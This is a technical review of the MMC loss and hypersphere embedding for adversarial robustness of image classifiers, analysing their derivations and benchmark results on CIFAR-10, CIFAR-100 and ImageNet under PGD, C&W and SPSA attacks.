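With preset centers, the MMC loss needs neither softmax nor a balancing weight. If a ten-class network mapped every image to the origin, its loss would be 50 per image, and for equally common classes any other shared point would give a higher loss. The network can reduce the loss further only by mapping different classes to different points. The group argued that center loss forces training to balance gathering each class against separating the classes, while the MMC loss fixes the separation in advance.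 They also reported that the MMC loss converged faster than softmax and needed little extra computation.

### Why the distance is squared

The group considered replacing the squared distance with either the plain distance, ‖z − μ_y‖, or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. Statisticians often prefer these losses when data contain errors, because outliers affect them less.

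The group wanted outliers to have more influence because the labels in image datasets like CIFAR-10 are mostly correct, and in adversarial training the outliers are the attacked images, which the network should learn from. The gradient of the squared form is z − μ_y, so it is nine times as large for a feature 9 units from its center as for one 1 unit away, whereas the plain distance gives both gradients the same magnitude.

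The group also compared the MMC loss with adversarial logit pairing, which keeps the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy close together. For a clean feature z and an attacked feature z′,

$$\|z-\mu_y\|^2+\|z'-\mu_y\|^2\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-z'\|^2$$

so pulling both toward the same center also limits the distance between them. This works only if training includes the clean image as well as the attacked one. The training commands on the project's code page, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, use attacked images only, so the clean term is absent from that setup.

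The squared distance also limits feature length, because the loss is at least ½(‖z‖ − 10)². A network therefore cannot keep reducing the loss by lengthening features that already point roughly the right way, as it can under softmax. Face recognition researchers had solved this problem by rescaling every feature to the same length. The group warned in its 2020 paper that this rescaling removes a degree of freedom and may limit what a network can learn, but its next method, hypersphere embedding, uses the same rescaling.

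### Results without adversarial training

The group trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and attacked each network with PGD, using steps of 2/255. An untargeted attack tries to move an image out of its class, and a targeted attack tries to move it into one chosen wrong class. For the MMC networks, the group used adaptive, or matched, attacks, which pushed the feature away from the center of its true class in the untargeted version and pulled it toward the center of the chosen class in the targeted version. In a test on MNIST with two-dimensional features, these attacks moved features much more efficiently than attacks using the standard objective.

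After 50 steps, accuracy was:

| Training loss (CIFAR-10) | Clean | 8/255, untargeted | 8/255, targeted | 16/255, untargeted | 16/255, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% | ≤1% | 2.6% | ≤1% |
| Softmax with center loss | 92.8% | 4.3% | ≤1% | 2.9% | ≤1% |
| Fixed centers, 2018 loss | 92.4% | 9.7% | ≤1% | 5.5% | ≤1% |
| Gaussian mixture with learned centers | 92.5% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
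| MMC, random centers | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 17.5% | 13.4% |

The row with random centers separates the effect of gathering the features from the effect of the optimal geometry. The group drew these centers at random from the sphere of radius 10 and trained with the same squared distance. Accuracy under the untargeted attack at 8/255 was 18.4%, compared with 3.6% for softmax. Spacing the centers equally added another 6.4 points, so most of the measured gain came from gathering the features and less than a third from the optimal geometry.

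These figures are only as reliable as the attacks. The untargeted attack can fail because it can push a feature away from its own center without moving it closer to another. In the earlier three-class example, the centers are (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66). If the attack moves a feature of the first class from (11, 0) to (12, 0) and beyond, the nearest center is still (10, 0).

In the paper's appendix, the group recommended the untargeted objective for lowering the network's confidence in the true class. To change the predicted label, they recommended the loss for the closest wrong class minus the loss for the true class, which pushes the feature straight toward the boundary. They used this second objective for the C&W attack and the untargeted one for PGD.

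The table shows signs of this weakness. An untargeted attack may end in any wrong class, so a thorough one should leave no more images correctly classified than a targeted one. At 16/255, the untargeted attack left the MMC network with 17.5% accuracy, while the targeted attack left it with 13.4%. More steps would not necessarily have helped, since the group found that PGD-100 and PGD-200 gave about the same accuracy as PGD-50. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later reported that aiming at each class center in turn cut the MMC network's accuracy to under 0.5% at a limit of 0.031.

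C&W results from the same group also point to limited robustness. The group measured the smallest successful change to each image as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For untargeted attacks, this length averaged 0.07 for softmax and 0.17 for MMC. Adversarial training with softmax raised the average to at least 0.63. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. Limiting the total length constrains an attacker differently from limiting each pixel value, but given the average of 0.17, it is surprising that a quarter of the images survived PGD at 8/255.

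The MMC network's margin over softmax was larger under SPSA than under PGD. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed images. Under untargeted SPSA at 8/255, accuracy was 1.2% for softmax and 56.9% for MMC. MMC's accuracy under PGD-50 was lower, at 24.8%, so SPSA was the weaker attack on the MMC network.

The group also added random noise to the test images. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, accuracy was 52.0% for softmax and 69.3% for MMC. Gradient masking cannot explain this gain, because adding noise involves no gradients. However, noise is a much easier test than an attack. Under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, accuracy was 83.5% for softmax and 87.2% for MMC.

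### Results with adversarial training

Adversarial training gives a more demanding comparison because the softmax baseline is already robust. The group trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255, using targeted attacks in one set of networks and untargeted attacks in the other. Under PGD-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Training attack and loss | Clean | 8/255, untargeted | 8/255, targeted | 16/255, untargeted | 16/255, targeted |
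|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% | 69.8% | 16.0% | 31.2% |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 67.0% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| Untargeted, softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% | 21.5% | 38.5% |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 70.1% | 27.7% | 39.9% |

When training used targeted attacks, the MMC loss raised accuracy at 8/255 by 5.7 points under the untargeted attack but lowered it by 2.8 points under the targeted attack. When training used untargeted attacks, which is more common, the MMC loss added 1.1 points. The 5.7-point gain mostly made up for the weaker training attack, since softmax already reached 53.9% with untargeted training. The best MMC network was about one point ahead of the best softmax network.

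The results look far more impressive at 16/255, where the MMC network with targeted training kept 45.1% accuracy. That was 29 points more than its softmax counterpart and only 8.4 points less than at 8/255. The group took such results as evidence that the MMC loss helps against attacks different from the one used in training.

Another possible explanation is that the attack was ineffective. At 16/255, accuracy under the untargeted attack was 12 to 17 points lower than under the targeted attack for the other three networks, but slightly higher for this one. The 45.1% accuracy is also well above the 30.65% that *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reported for ten-step PGD training at 16/255, although the two papers used different networks and test settings. The MMC network with untargeted training used the same loss and reached only 27.7%.

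The differences were smaller under the other attacks. With targeted adversarial training, the average change an untargeted C&W attack needed rose from 0.63 for softmax to 0.85 for MMC. With untargeted training, it rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Under untargeted SPSA at 8/255, MMC raised accuracy by 1.4 points for the network with targeted training and 2.6 points for the one with untargeted training.

### CIFAR-100 and deeper networks

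CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with fewer images in each. The group tested networks of two depths on it without adversarial training. Under the same PGD-50 attacks, accuracy was:

| Network and loss (CIFAR-100) | Clean | 8/255, untargeted | 8/255, targeted | 16/255, untargeted | 16/255, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, softmax | 72.3% | 7.4% | ≤1% | 4.7% | ≤1% |
| ResNet-32, MMC | 71.9% | 21.9% | 15.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
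| ResNet-110, softmax | 74.8% | 7.3% | ≤1% | 4.5% | ≤1% |
| ResNet-110, MMC | 73.2% | 16.5% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 13.9% |

The MMC networks again scored well above softmax, but their clean accuracy was 0.4 to 1.6 points lower. The C&W attack also needed a larger change to fool them, 0.085 compared with 0.047 for softmax on the ResNet-32. Both changes are about half or two-thirds the size of those on CIFAR-10. The group explained that with more classes, an untargeted attacker can more easily find a nearby wrong class.

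The group concluded that the MMC loss makes better use of deeper networks than softmax does. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion, since moving from ResNet-32 to ResNet-110 raised the MMC network's accuracy under untargeted PGD-50 from 24.8% to 31.4%, while softmax stayed near 3%. On CIFAR-100, the deeper MMC network did better under the targeted attack but worse under the untargeted one. Under the stronger attack for each network, accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 15.1% to 16.5% with depth.

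Fixed, equally spaced centers may be too rigid for some datasets. For these, the group proposed an elastic version, which lets the centers move during training but penalizes movement away from their preset positions, and a hierarchical version, which places the centers of related classes close together. They left experiments on both to future work.

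## The case for comparing only angles: hypersphere embedding in adversarial training

The MMC loss replaced softmax and fixed the class centers in advance. With hypersphere embedding (HE), Pang and colleagues kept softmax and adversarial training, let the network learn its own class weights, and changed only how the last layer scores a feature. HE gives all features the same length and all class weights the same length, and during training the true class's score must exceed the others by a set margin. The method is named for the hypersphere, the higher-dimensional version of a sphere, because vectors of equal length all end on its surface.

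Face recognition researchers had developed all of these operations a few years earlier for a problem unrelated to adversarial attacks.

### The origin in face recognition

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The people in them are usually not in the training set, so the system discards the last layer, which has one weight vector per training identity, and compares the photographs' features by the cosine of the angle between them. This comparison ignores feature length, although softmax training rewards longer features. In *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa objected that softmax does not train features to have a high cosine for photographs of the same person and a low one for different people. They responded by forcing all features to the same length.

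In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) instead gave each class weight length 1 and removed the biases, so that with two classes the decision boundary lies exactly midway between the two weight vectors. They also made the training condition stricter by requiring a feature of class 1 to satisfy cos(mθ₁) > cos θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the feature's angles to the two weights and m is a whole number of at least 2. If the weights are 90 degrees apart, a feature between them belongs to class 1 without the margin when it lies within 45 degrees of the first weight. With m = 2, training pushes the feature to within 30 degrees, which leaves an empty band 30 degrees wide between the classes.

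Multiplying the angle made training difficult. The cosine of mθ starts to rise again once mθ passes 180 degrees, so Liu and colleagues had to replace it with a piecewise function. Liu, Wen and colleagues later acknowledged in *SphereFace Revived* (2021) that the original method was severely unstable in training.

*NormFace*, also from 2017, normalized both features and class weights during training. It improved accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild by only 0.2% to 0.4%, but the two models it started from were already above 98%. A classifier of this kind has no bias and picks the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the feature, as *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) explains.

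When features and weights are normalized to length 1, their cosines only run from −1 to 1, and the softmax loss gets stuck at a very high value, according to the survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018). Even a perfect ten-class network, with each feature exactly on its class weight and the weights as far apart as possible, would have a loss of 1.38, compared with 2.30 for random guessing. The usual remedy is to multiply all the cosines by a constant, the scale s, which is typically 64 in face recognition, according to *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026).

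The Tsinghua group adopted the version from *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of multiplying the angle by it. The subtracted margin is the same for every feature, whereas the SphereFace margin shrinks with the angle and vanishes at zero. On MegaFace, a test that requires finding the right photograph among more than a million others, the first match was correct 54.85% of the time with ordinary softmax, 72.72% with the SphereFace loss and 77.11% with the CosFace loss.

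### The three operations

Feature normalization (FN) and weight normalization (WN) replace the feature z and each class weight W_l by

$$\tilde z = s\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad \widetilde W_l = \frac{W_l}{\|W_l\|}$$

With no bias, the logit for class l is s·cos θ_l, where θ_l is the angle between the feature and that class's weight. The angular margin (AM) enters only in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^m = -\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

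In the earlier example, a feature has a cosine of 0.5 with the true class and 0.3 with the other. Pang and colleagues set s to 15 on CIFAR-10, so the logits are 7.5 and 4.5, the gap between them is 3, and the loss is 0.049. The network can no longer reduce that loss by lengthening the feature. With their margin of m = 0.2, the true class's logit in the loss drops to 4.5, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training now pushes the feature strongly toward its class weight, whereas ordinary softmax would barely move it. At test time the network picks the largest cosine, without the margin.

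Wang and colleagues pointed out that a subtracted margin works badly without feature normalization. Suppose the cosine is 0.4 for the true class and 0.3 for the other class, and the margin is 0.2. The classification is correct, but subtracting the margin puts the true class 0.1 behind. The loss is then 2.13 at feature length 20 and 0.97 at length 5, so training can reduce the loss by shortening the feature without changing its direction.

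Wang and colleagues also derived limits on both settings. If a feature that lies exactly on its class weight should get a probability of at least P, then for L classes

$$s \ge \frac{L-1}{L}\,\log\frac{(L-1)P}{1-P}$$

For ten classes and P = 0.99, the scale must be at least 6.1, so 15 is ample. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it must be at least 11.5. Pang and colleagues used s = 10 there, which limits any class's probability to about 96% if the class weights are equally spaced.

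The margin can be at most L/(L−1), or 1.11 for ten classes. This is the cosine gap at the corners of the regular simplex, the arrangement that the Max-Mahalanobis centers also use, but here the network has to learn it. The practical limit is much lower. In the CosFace experiments, accuracy stopped improving at m = 0.35, and training failed to converge above 0.45.

HE changes both the attack and the network update in adversarial training. In PGD-AT, the attack maximizes cross-entropy on the normalized logits without a margin, and the network then trains on the attacked image with the margin. TRADES applies the margin only to the clean-image term, and its penalty for changing the prediction under attack uses normalized outputs without a margin. ALP applies the margin to both the clean and the attacked image and measures the distance between their normalized logits.

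An image classifier keeps its last layer at test time, so the mismatch that concerned face recognition researchers does not arise. Pang and colleagues therefore looked to the gradients of adversarial training for other reasons to expect hypersphere embedding to help.

### Turning the attack toward the angle

Their first argument concerns the attack. It starts from a standard fact, which they state as Lemma 1. If the loss is roughly linear within the perturbation limit, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign:

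$$x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \qquad L(x^*) = L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. PGD applies the same rule in smaller steps, so what matters is where the gradient points. Lemma 2 works this out for cross-entropy:

$$\nabla_{x'} L = -\sum_{l\neq y} p_l(x')\,\nabla_{x'}\big((W_y-W_l)^\top z'\big)$$

Here x′ is the partly attacked image, z′ is its feature, and p_l(x′) is the probability of the wrong class l. Each wrong class contributes the gradient that narrows its gap to the true class, weighted by its probability.

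The next step is an approximation, Equation 10 in the paper. Let y* be the class that the network predicts once the attack has finished. Pang and colleagues assume that y* is already far more probable than any other wrong class, and they drop the rest of the sum. The TRADES version also assumes that the network is confident about the clean image. Write φ for the angle between the feature and the difference W_y − W_{y*}. The decision boundary between the two classes lies at φ = 90 degrees, and each step of the attack moves the pixels along

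$$-\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}(\|z'\|\cos\varphi)\big)$$

By the product rule, the gradient inside the sign has two parts, cos φ·∇‖z′‖ and ‖z′‖·∇cos φ. The attack can therefore narrow the logit gap by shortening the feature or by turning it, but only turning brings it closer to the boundary. With feature normalization the length is constant, and the direction becomes

$$-\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\cos\varphi\big)$$

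The two directions can disagree about individual pixels. Suppose the feature has length 10 and cos φ is 0.2, and brightening a certain pixel lengthens the feature at a rate of 3 while lowering the cosine at a rate of 0.05. The gap then changes at a rate of 0.2 × 3 − 10 × 0.05 = +0.1, so the ordinary attack darkens the pixel to shrink the gap, even though this turns the feature away from the boundary. The normalized attack brightens the pixel because that lowers the cosine. Once cos φ falls to 0.1, the rate is −0.2 and both attacks brighten the pixel. The length term shrinks as the feature nears the boundary, so normalization makes the most difference for images that start far from it.

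Pang and colleagues conclude from this that an attack on normalized features needs fewer steps to cross the boundary. Training could then produce strong adversarial examples in fewer steps.

A network with normalized features has no length term in its gradient, regardless of how the probabilities are spread. The approximation in Equation 10 is needed only for the further claim that each step reduces cos φ as fast as possible. That claim fits an ordinary, overconfident network, but adversarially trained networks tend to spread their probability over more classes. The attack then follows a weighted mixture of several gaps, which may not be the fastest route across any one boundary.

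Pang and colleagues ran a two-step PGD attack on a network that had no adversarial training. The attack left 50.37% of the images correctly classified without feature normalization and 33.75% with it, so the normalized attack was clearly faster. However, normalizing the features also rescales the logits, and Croce and Hein found that dividing the logits by a constant can by itself make a cross-entropy attack much stronger. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether normalization gave the attack a better direction or kept rounding or saturation from spoiling the gradient.

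In the other experiment, they trained networks with one to seven PGD steps and tested each under PGD-20. A network trained with HE and three steps was more robust than one trained with seven steps but no HE. Three-step training needs four gradient computations per batch, compared with eight for seven steps, so this would halve the gradient computation. The result is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because HE raised accuracy under PGD-20 by about five points even at ten training steps. A gain of that size could put the three-step network ahead even if its training attacks converged no faster.

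### Keeping weight on hard images

The second argument moves from the attack to the update of the network. With ω for the parameters below the last layer and φ_l for the angle between the feature and W_y − W_l, ordinary training on one image moves the parameters along

$$\sum_{l\neq y} p_l\,\|W_y-W_l\|\,\big(\cos\varphi_l\,\nabla_\omega\|z\| + \|z\|\,\nabla_\omega\cos\varphi_l\big)$$

The first term in the bracket makes the feature longer if it already points the right way. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) proves that lengthening the feature of a correctly classified image always lowers its softmax loss, though the method it proposes aims to make features even longer. In face recognition, Wang and colleagues observed that easy images end up with much longer features than hard ones, and that this extra length makes up for the easy images' mediocre cosines.

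Feature normalization removes the length term and leaves

$$\sum_{l\neq y} s\,p_l\,\|W_y-W_l\|\,\nabla_\omega\cos\varphi_l$$

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so easy images soon contribute little, and Pang and colleagues expect hard images to dominate later training. They compare this to curriculum learning, in which a network sees easy examples first and hard ones later.

Normalization also changes how much each image affects training. Dividing a feature vector by its length divides the gradient that flows back through it by the same length, so short features get larger updates. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) plots this effect for a scale of s = 30. Features shorter than 30 get a larger gradient than they would without normalization, and longer ones get a smaller one. Low-quality photographs usually have short features, so normalization increases their influence on training.

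Ordinary softmax already favors hard images to some extent, because the factor p_l shrinks as the network becomes more confident about an image. Normalization also prevents training from being spent on increasing vector lengths for easy images.

In adversarial training, the hard images are mostly the attacked ones. To test whether HE gives these images more influence on training, Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 70 epochs and measured, in each layer, the ratio of the parameter gradient's size on attacked images to its size on the clean originals. The ratio was higher with HE, as they had predicted, but this comparison doesn't show whether the attacked images contributed more or the clean images contributed less.

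### Evening out the class weights

The case for normalizing class weights starts from how training updates them. For a batch of images, gradient descent moves W_l along

$$\sum_{x\in\text{class } l} z(x) \;-\; \sum_{x} p_l(x)\,z(x)$$

Each image of class l pulls the weight of class l toward the image's feature. Every image also pushes that weight away from its feature, in proportion to the probability the classifier assigns to class l for that image. A class with more images, or with more easy images, which have long features, therefore tends to have a longer weight. A longer weight generally gives the class larger scores, which biases the classifier toward it.

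CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but Pang and colleagues argue that the attack introduces an imbalance. An untargeted attack pushes each image toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and nothing controls how often each class is the destination. An image pushed over the boundary into a wrong class y* also has a low probability for its true class y, so it causes a large update to W_y. Because the image's feature lies on the y* side, W_y drifts toward W_{y*} in both length and direction, and the weights oscillate during training. Normalization removes the oscillation in length but not in direction.

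Pang and colleagues give no such derivation for the angular margin. They justify it by earlier findings that networks with large margins are more robust, and by its success in face recognition. In that field, Wang and colleagues had argued that a classifier without a margin is fragile because any small perturbation near the boundary can flip its decision. They had noise in mind, and their argument concerns perturbations to features rather than pixels.

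### Which operation does the work

Pang and colleagues switched the operations on one at a time, with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and with FreeAT, the method that reuses each gradient computation, on ImageNet. Robust accuracy was:

| Operations | CIFAR-10, PGD-AT, under PGD-20 | ImageNet, FreeAT with ResNet-50, under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.97% | 31.39% |
| Weight normalization | 53.93% | 31.68% |
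| Feature normalization | 54.46% | 38.92% |
| Both normalizations | 58.95% | 39.20% |
| Both, plus margin (HE) | 59.36% | 39.85% |

On ImageNet, feature normalization alone accounted for 7.5 points of the 8.5-point gain, and Pang and colleagues called it the most critical part of HE. The CIFAR-10 results do not support that ranking, because feature normalization alone added half a point and weight normalization alone added nothing, but the two together added five points.

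The derivations treat the two normalizations as separate improvements, so they do not predict this. One possible explanation is that the logit is the product of a cosine and the lengths of the features and class weights, so if only one length is fixed, training can still lower the loss by increasing the other. Fixing both bounds the logits, and the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that this bound accounts for much of the gain. It is unclear why the class weights did not compensate for fixed feature lengths in this way on ImageNet.

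The ceiling matters for measurement as well as training, because the cross-entropy attack that produced these figures is sensitive to the size of the logits.

Pang and colleagues also varied the scale and margin of TRADES with HE on CIFAR-10. TRADES without HE had 84.62% accuracy on clean images and 56.48% under PGD-20.

| Scale s | Margin m | Under PGD-20 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 60.35% | 82.53% |
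| 15 | 0.1 | 61.13% | 85.00% |
| 15 | 0.2 | 62.02% | 84.88% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 61.54% | 82.99% |
| 15 | 0.4 | 58.05% | 78.05% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 56.27% | 74.71% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50.33% | 89.34% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 58.75% | 85.70% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 60.17% | 85.30% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 57.51% | 77.67% |

Even without a margin, HE was 3.9 points more accurate than plain TRADES under PGD-20. A margin of 0.2 added a further 1.7 points and raised clean accuracy by more than two points. Both accuracies fell quickly beyond a margin of 0.3, and at 0.5 the network was slightly less robust than plain TRADES and ten points less accurate on clean images.

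Over most of its range, increasing the scale s raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. At s = 1, a ten-class network with equally spaced weights can give no class more than about 25% probability. The network with s = 1 had the best clean accuracy in the table and the worst robust accuracy. Increasing the scale to 15 raised robust accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Increasing it further to 20 lowered both.

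In these results, a badly chosen scale or margin can eliminate the gain from HE, so it needs tuning. Pang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results use s = 15 and m = 0.2, the setting that gave TRADES with HE its highest PGD-20 accuracy in the sweep. Most neighboring settings still beat plain TRADES by two points or more, so choosing the best setting explains only a small part of the gain.

### A variant for strong attacks

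Pang and colleagues themselves pointed out a weakness in the curriculum argument. A hard clean image comes back in every epoch, so it can gradually come to dominate training. An attacked image appears only once, because the next epoch generates a new one, so the network has a single update in which to learn from it.

The cosine is badly suited to this. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\omega\cos\varphi = -\sin\varphi\,\nabla_\omega\varphi$$

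An attack that barely crosses the boundary leaves the feature near φ = 90 degrees, where the sine is 1. A strong attack might push it to 150 degrees, where the sine is 0.5, so the image that the network gets more badly wrong has half as much influence on the angle. Pang and colleagues feared that training would overlook the strong attacks and overfit to the simple ones.

They suggested two corrections. One multiplies the gradient by a factor that cancels the sine for features past the boundary. The other, which is easier to program, replaces the logit s·cos θ_l with −s·θ_l, with the angle computed in radians by arccosine. They called this version modified hypersphere embedding, or m-HE. In the running example, the two angles are 1.047 and 1.266, so the logit gap at s = 15 is 3.3 instead of 3. The cosine and angle logits give similar gaps for a feature like this one, but they differ more for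 features far from their class weight, where the cosine flattens out.

The m-HE variant improved slightly on plain HE when training used only attacked images, as in PGD-AT, FreeAT and FastAT. Pang and colleagues found that plain HE worked better with ALP and TRADES, which also train on clean images. This fits their reasoning, since they intended m-HE for strong adversarial examples, but the differences are mostly below one point.

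### Gains under PGD

The main CIFAR-10 experiments trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network much larger than the ResNet-32 of the earlier papers, for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. For testing, Pang and colleagues followed the TRADES paper's settings, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and a step size of 0.003. The attack maximized cross-entropy on each network's own output, which for the HE networks is the scaled cosines without the margin.

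| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% |
| PGD-AT with m-HE | 86.25% | 59.90% | 58.46% |
| ALP | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% |
| ALP with HE | 89.91% | 57.69% | 51.78% |
| ALP with m-HE | 89.23% | 57.09% | 53.34% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% |
| TRADES with HE | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% |
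| TRADES with m-HE | 84.30% | 61.83% | 60.43% |

HE raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 5.4 points for PGD-AT and 5.5 for TRADES, with little change in clean accuracy. With 500 attack steps, the gains were about six points for both methods. The extra 480 steps reduced accuracy less for the HE networks than for the plain ones, which is consistent with the claim that PGD needs fewer steps to succeed on normalized features.

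With ALP, by contrast, the gain from HE shrank from 5.4 points under PGD-20 to 1.7 under PGD-500, because the longer attack lowered the HE network's accuracy by almost six points and the plain network's by about two. Twenty steps were far too few against normalized features, the opposite of what the analysis predicts. m-HE also beat HE on ALP under the stronger attack, which weakens the pattern that Pang and colleagues saw in the variants.

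All of these figures come from cross-entropy PGD, and the gains were much smaller under some other attacks. Under 80 iterations of SPSA, HE added no more than 0.3 points to any of the three methods.

### Fast training and ImageNet

HE adds only a few normalizations to the last layer, so its cost is small next to that of generating attacks. Pang and colleagues measured it on the two cheapest forms of adversarial training, where any overhead would be easiest to see. On CIFAR-10, with a single GPU, they obtained:

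| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAT, 30 epochs | 83.80% | 46.40% | 11.38 min |
| FastAT with HE | 82.58% | 52.55% | 11.48 min |
| FastAT with m-HE | 83.14% | 53.49% | 11.49 min |
| FreeAT, 10 epochs | 77.21% | 46.14% | 15.78 min |
| FreeAT with HE | 76.85% | 50.98% | 15.87 min |
| FreeAT with m-HE | 77.59% | 51.85% | 15.91 min |

The extra time was under 1% in every case. FastAT gained 6.2 points with HE and 7.1 with m-HE. After eleven and a half minutes of training, FastAT with m-HE came within half a point of the 53.97% that ten-step PGD-AT reached on a much longer schedule. However, the two figures come from different attacks, and PGD-AT had a higher clean accuracy.

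Adversarial training on ImageNet usually takes tens or hundreds of GPUs. Pang and colleagues used FreeAT, which ran on four, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, s = 10 and m = 0.2. They tested four architectures, again with PGD:

| Architecture | Clean, without HE | Clean, with HE | PGD-50, without HE | PGD-50, with HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.28% | 61.83% | 31.39% | 39.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.20% | 65.41% | 35.87% | 42.60% |
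| WRN-50-2 | 64.18% | 65.28% | 35.38% | 43.47% |
| WRN-101-2 | 66.15% | 66.37% | 38.23% | 45.04% |

The gains were between 6.7 and 8.5 points, larger than on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy rose slightly each time. Under this attack, a ResNet-50 with HE was more robust than a much larger WRN-101-2 without HE. Pang and colleagues also published pictures of the perturbations that fool these networks. They considered the HE network's perturbations closer to human perception because the outlines were sharper, though this is a judgment by eye.

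### Corrupted images

The last group of tests used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain the standard test images after 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Like the random-noise tests of the MMC loss, these tests involved no attacker, so gradient masking cannot inflate the results.

HE raised the average accuracy of PGD-AT across all corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 77.23% to 77.29%, and that of TRADES from 75.36% to 75.78%. ALP gained more, rising from 77.73% to 80.55%, but most of that gain came from a 2.7-point increase in clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, HE raised the accuracy of FreeAT from 28.22% to 30.04%, and its clean accuracy also rose by 1.6 points.

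Some losses don't show in the averages. On ImageNet-C, HE raised accuracy under frost (23.47% to 28.35%) and brightness changes (45.18% to 49.88%), but lowered it under all three kinds of noise. Accuracy under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, fell from 22.34% to 19.86%. Pang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that HE partly keeps a network from overfitting to the attack it trained on. PGD-AT and TRADES improved by less than half a point on CIFAR-10-C, which is weak evidence for this, especially compared with the gains of more than five points under PGD.

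## Does distance between features protect the input?

The MMC loss trains features to lie near the Max-Mahalanobis centers, but an attacker changes the image's pixels. With ten classes and centers of length 10, a feature at its center lies 7.45 units from the nearest decision boundary. That distance protects the image only if no change within the perturbation limit can move the feature that far. Neither the 2018 theorem about separating the centers nor the later density theorems address how far a feature moves when the pixels change.

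### From feature margin to input margin

The missing quantity is the network's sensitivity, meaning how many units the feature moves per unit of change in the image. Suppose that near some image x the sensitivity never exceeds K:

$$\|Z(x+\delta)-Z(x)\| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

Here Z(x) is the feature the network computes for x, and ‖δ‖ is the total length of the pixel change. An input whose feature is at its class center therefore keeps its label under any change shorter than 7.45/K. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total length of up to 1.74, so a K of about 4.3 or less would guarantee that the label doesn't change.

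The MMC loss contains no term for K. For example, suppose each image is a single pixel, with brightness 0.40 to 0.45 in class A and 0.55 to 0.60 in class B, and the class centers are −10 and +10. A network that outputs exactly −10 for every A image and +10 for every B image has an MMC loss of zero, wherever between 0.45 and 0.55 its output switches. If it switches at 0.46, brightening an A image from 0.45 by just over 0.01 changes its label. If it switches at 0.50, the same image can withstand a change of almost 0.05. The two networks have the same loss, distance between centers and feature density, so minimizing the loss does not favor the more robust one.

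Longer centers do not close the gap either. Doubling the length of every center and every feature doubles the feature margin from 7.45 to 14.9, but it also doubles K. The classifier still assigns every image the same label, so every adversarial example still works.

The Tsinghua group's measurements give a rough idea of K. Without adversarial training, the C&W attack needed a pixel change with an average length of 0.17 to fool the MMC network. For a change that small to move a feature 7.45 units, the sensitivity must be about 44. Test images do not start exactly at their centers, but even a feature that started halfway to the boundary would need a sensitivity of about 22, which is still far above 4.3.

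### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training with the MMC loss does constrain how far the feature moves, because it penalizes the attacked image's distance from the center:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \tfrac{1}{2}\|Z(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|^2\Big]$$

If the inner maximum for an image is below 27.8, which is half the square of 7.45, every permitted version of the image has a feature less than 7.45 units from the true center. The centers are 14.9 units apart, so no other center can be closer, and the label cannot change. Training without attacks controls the loss only for the unperturbed image (δ = 0).

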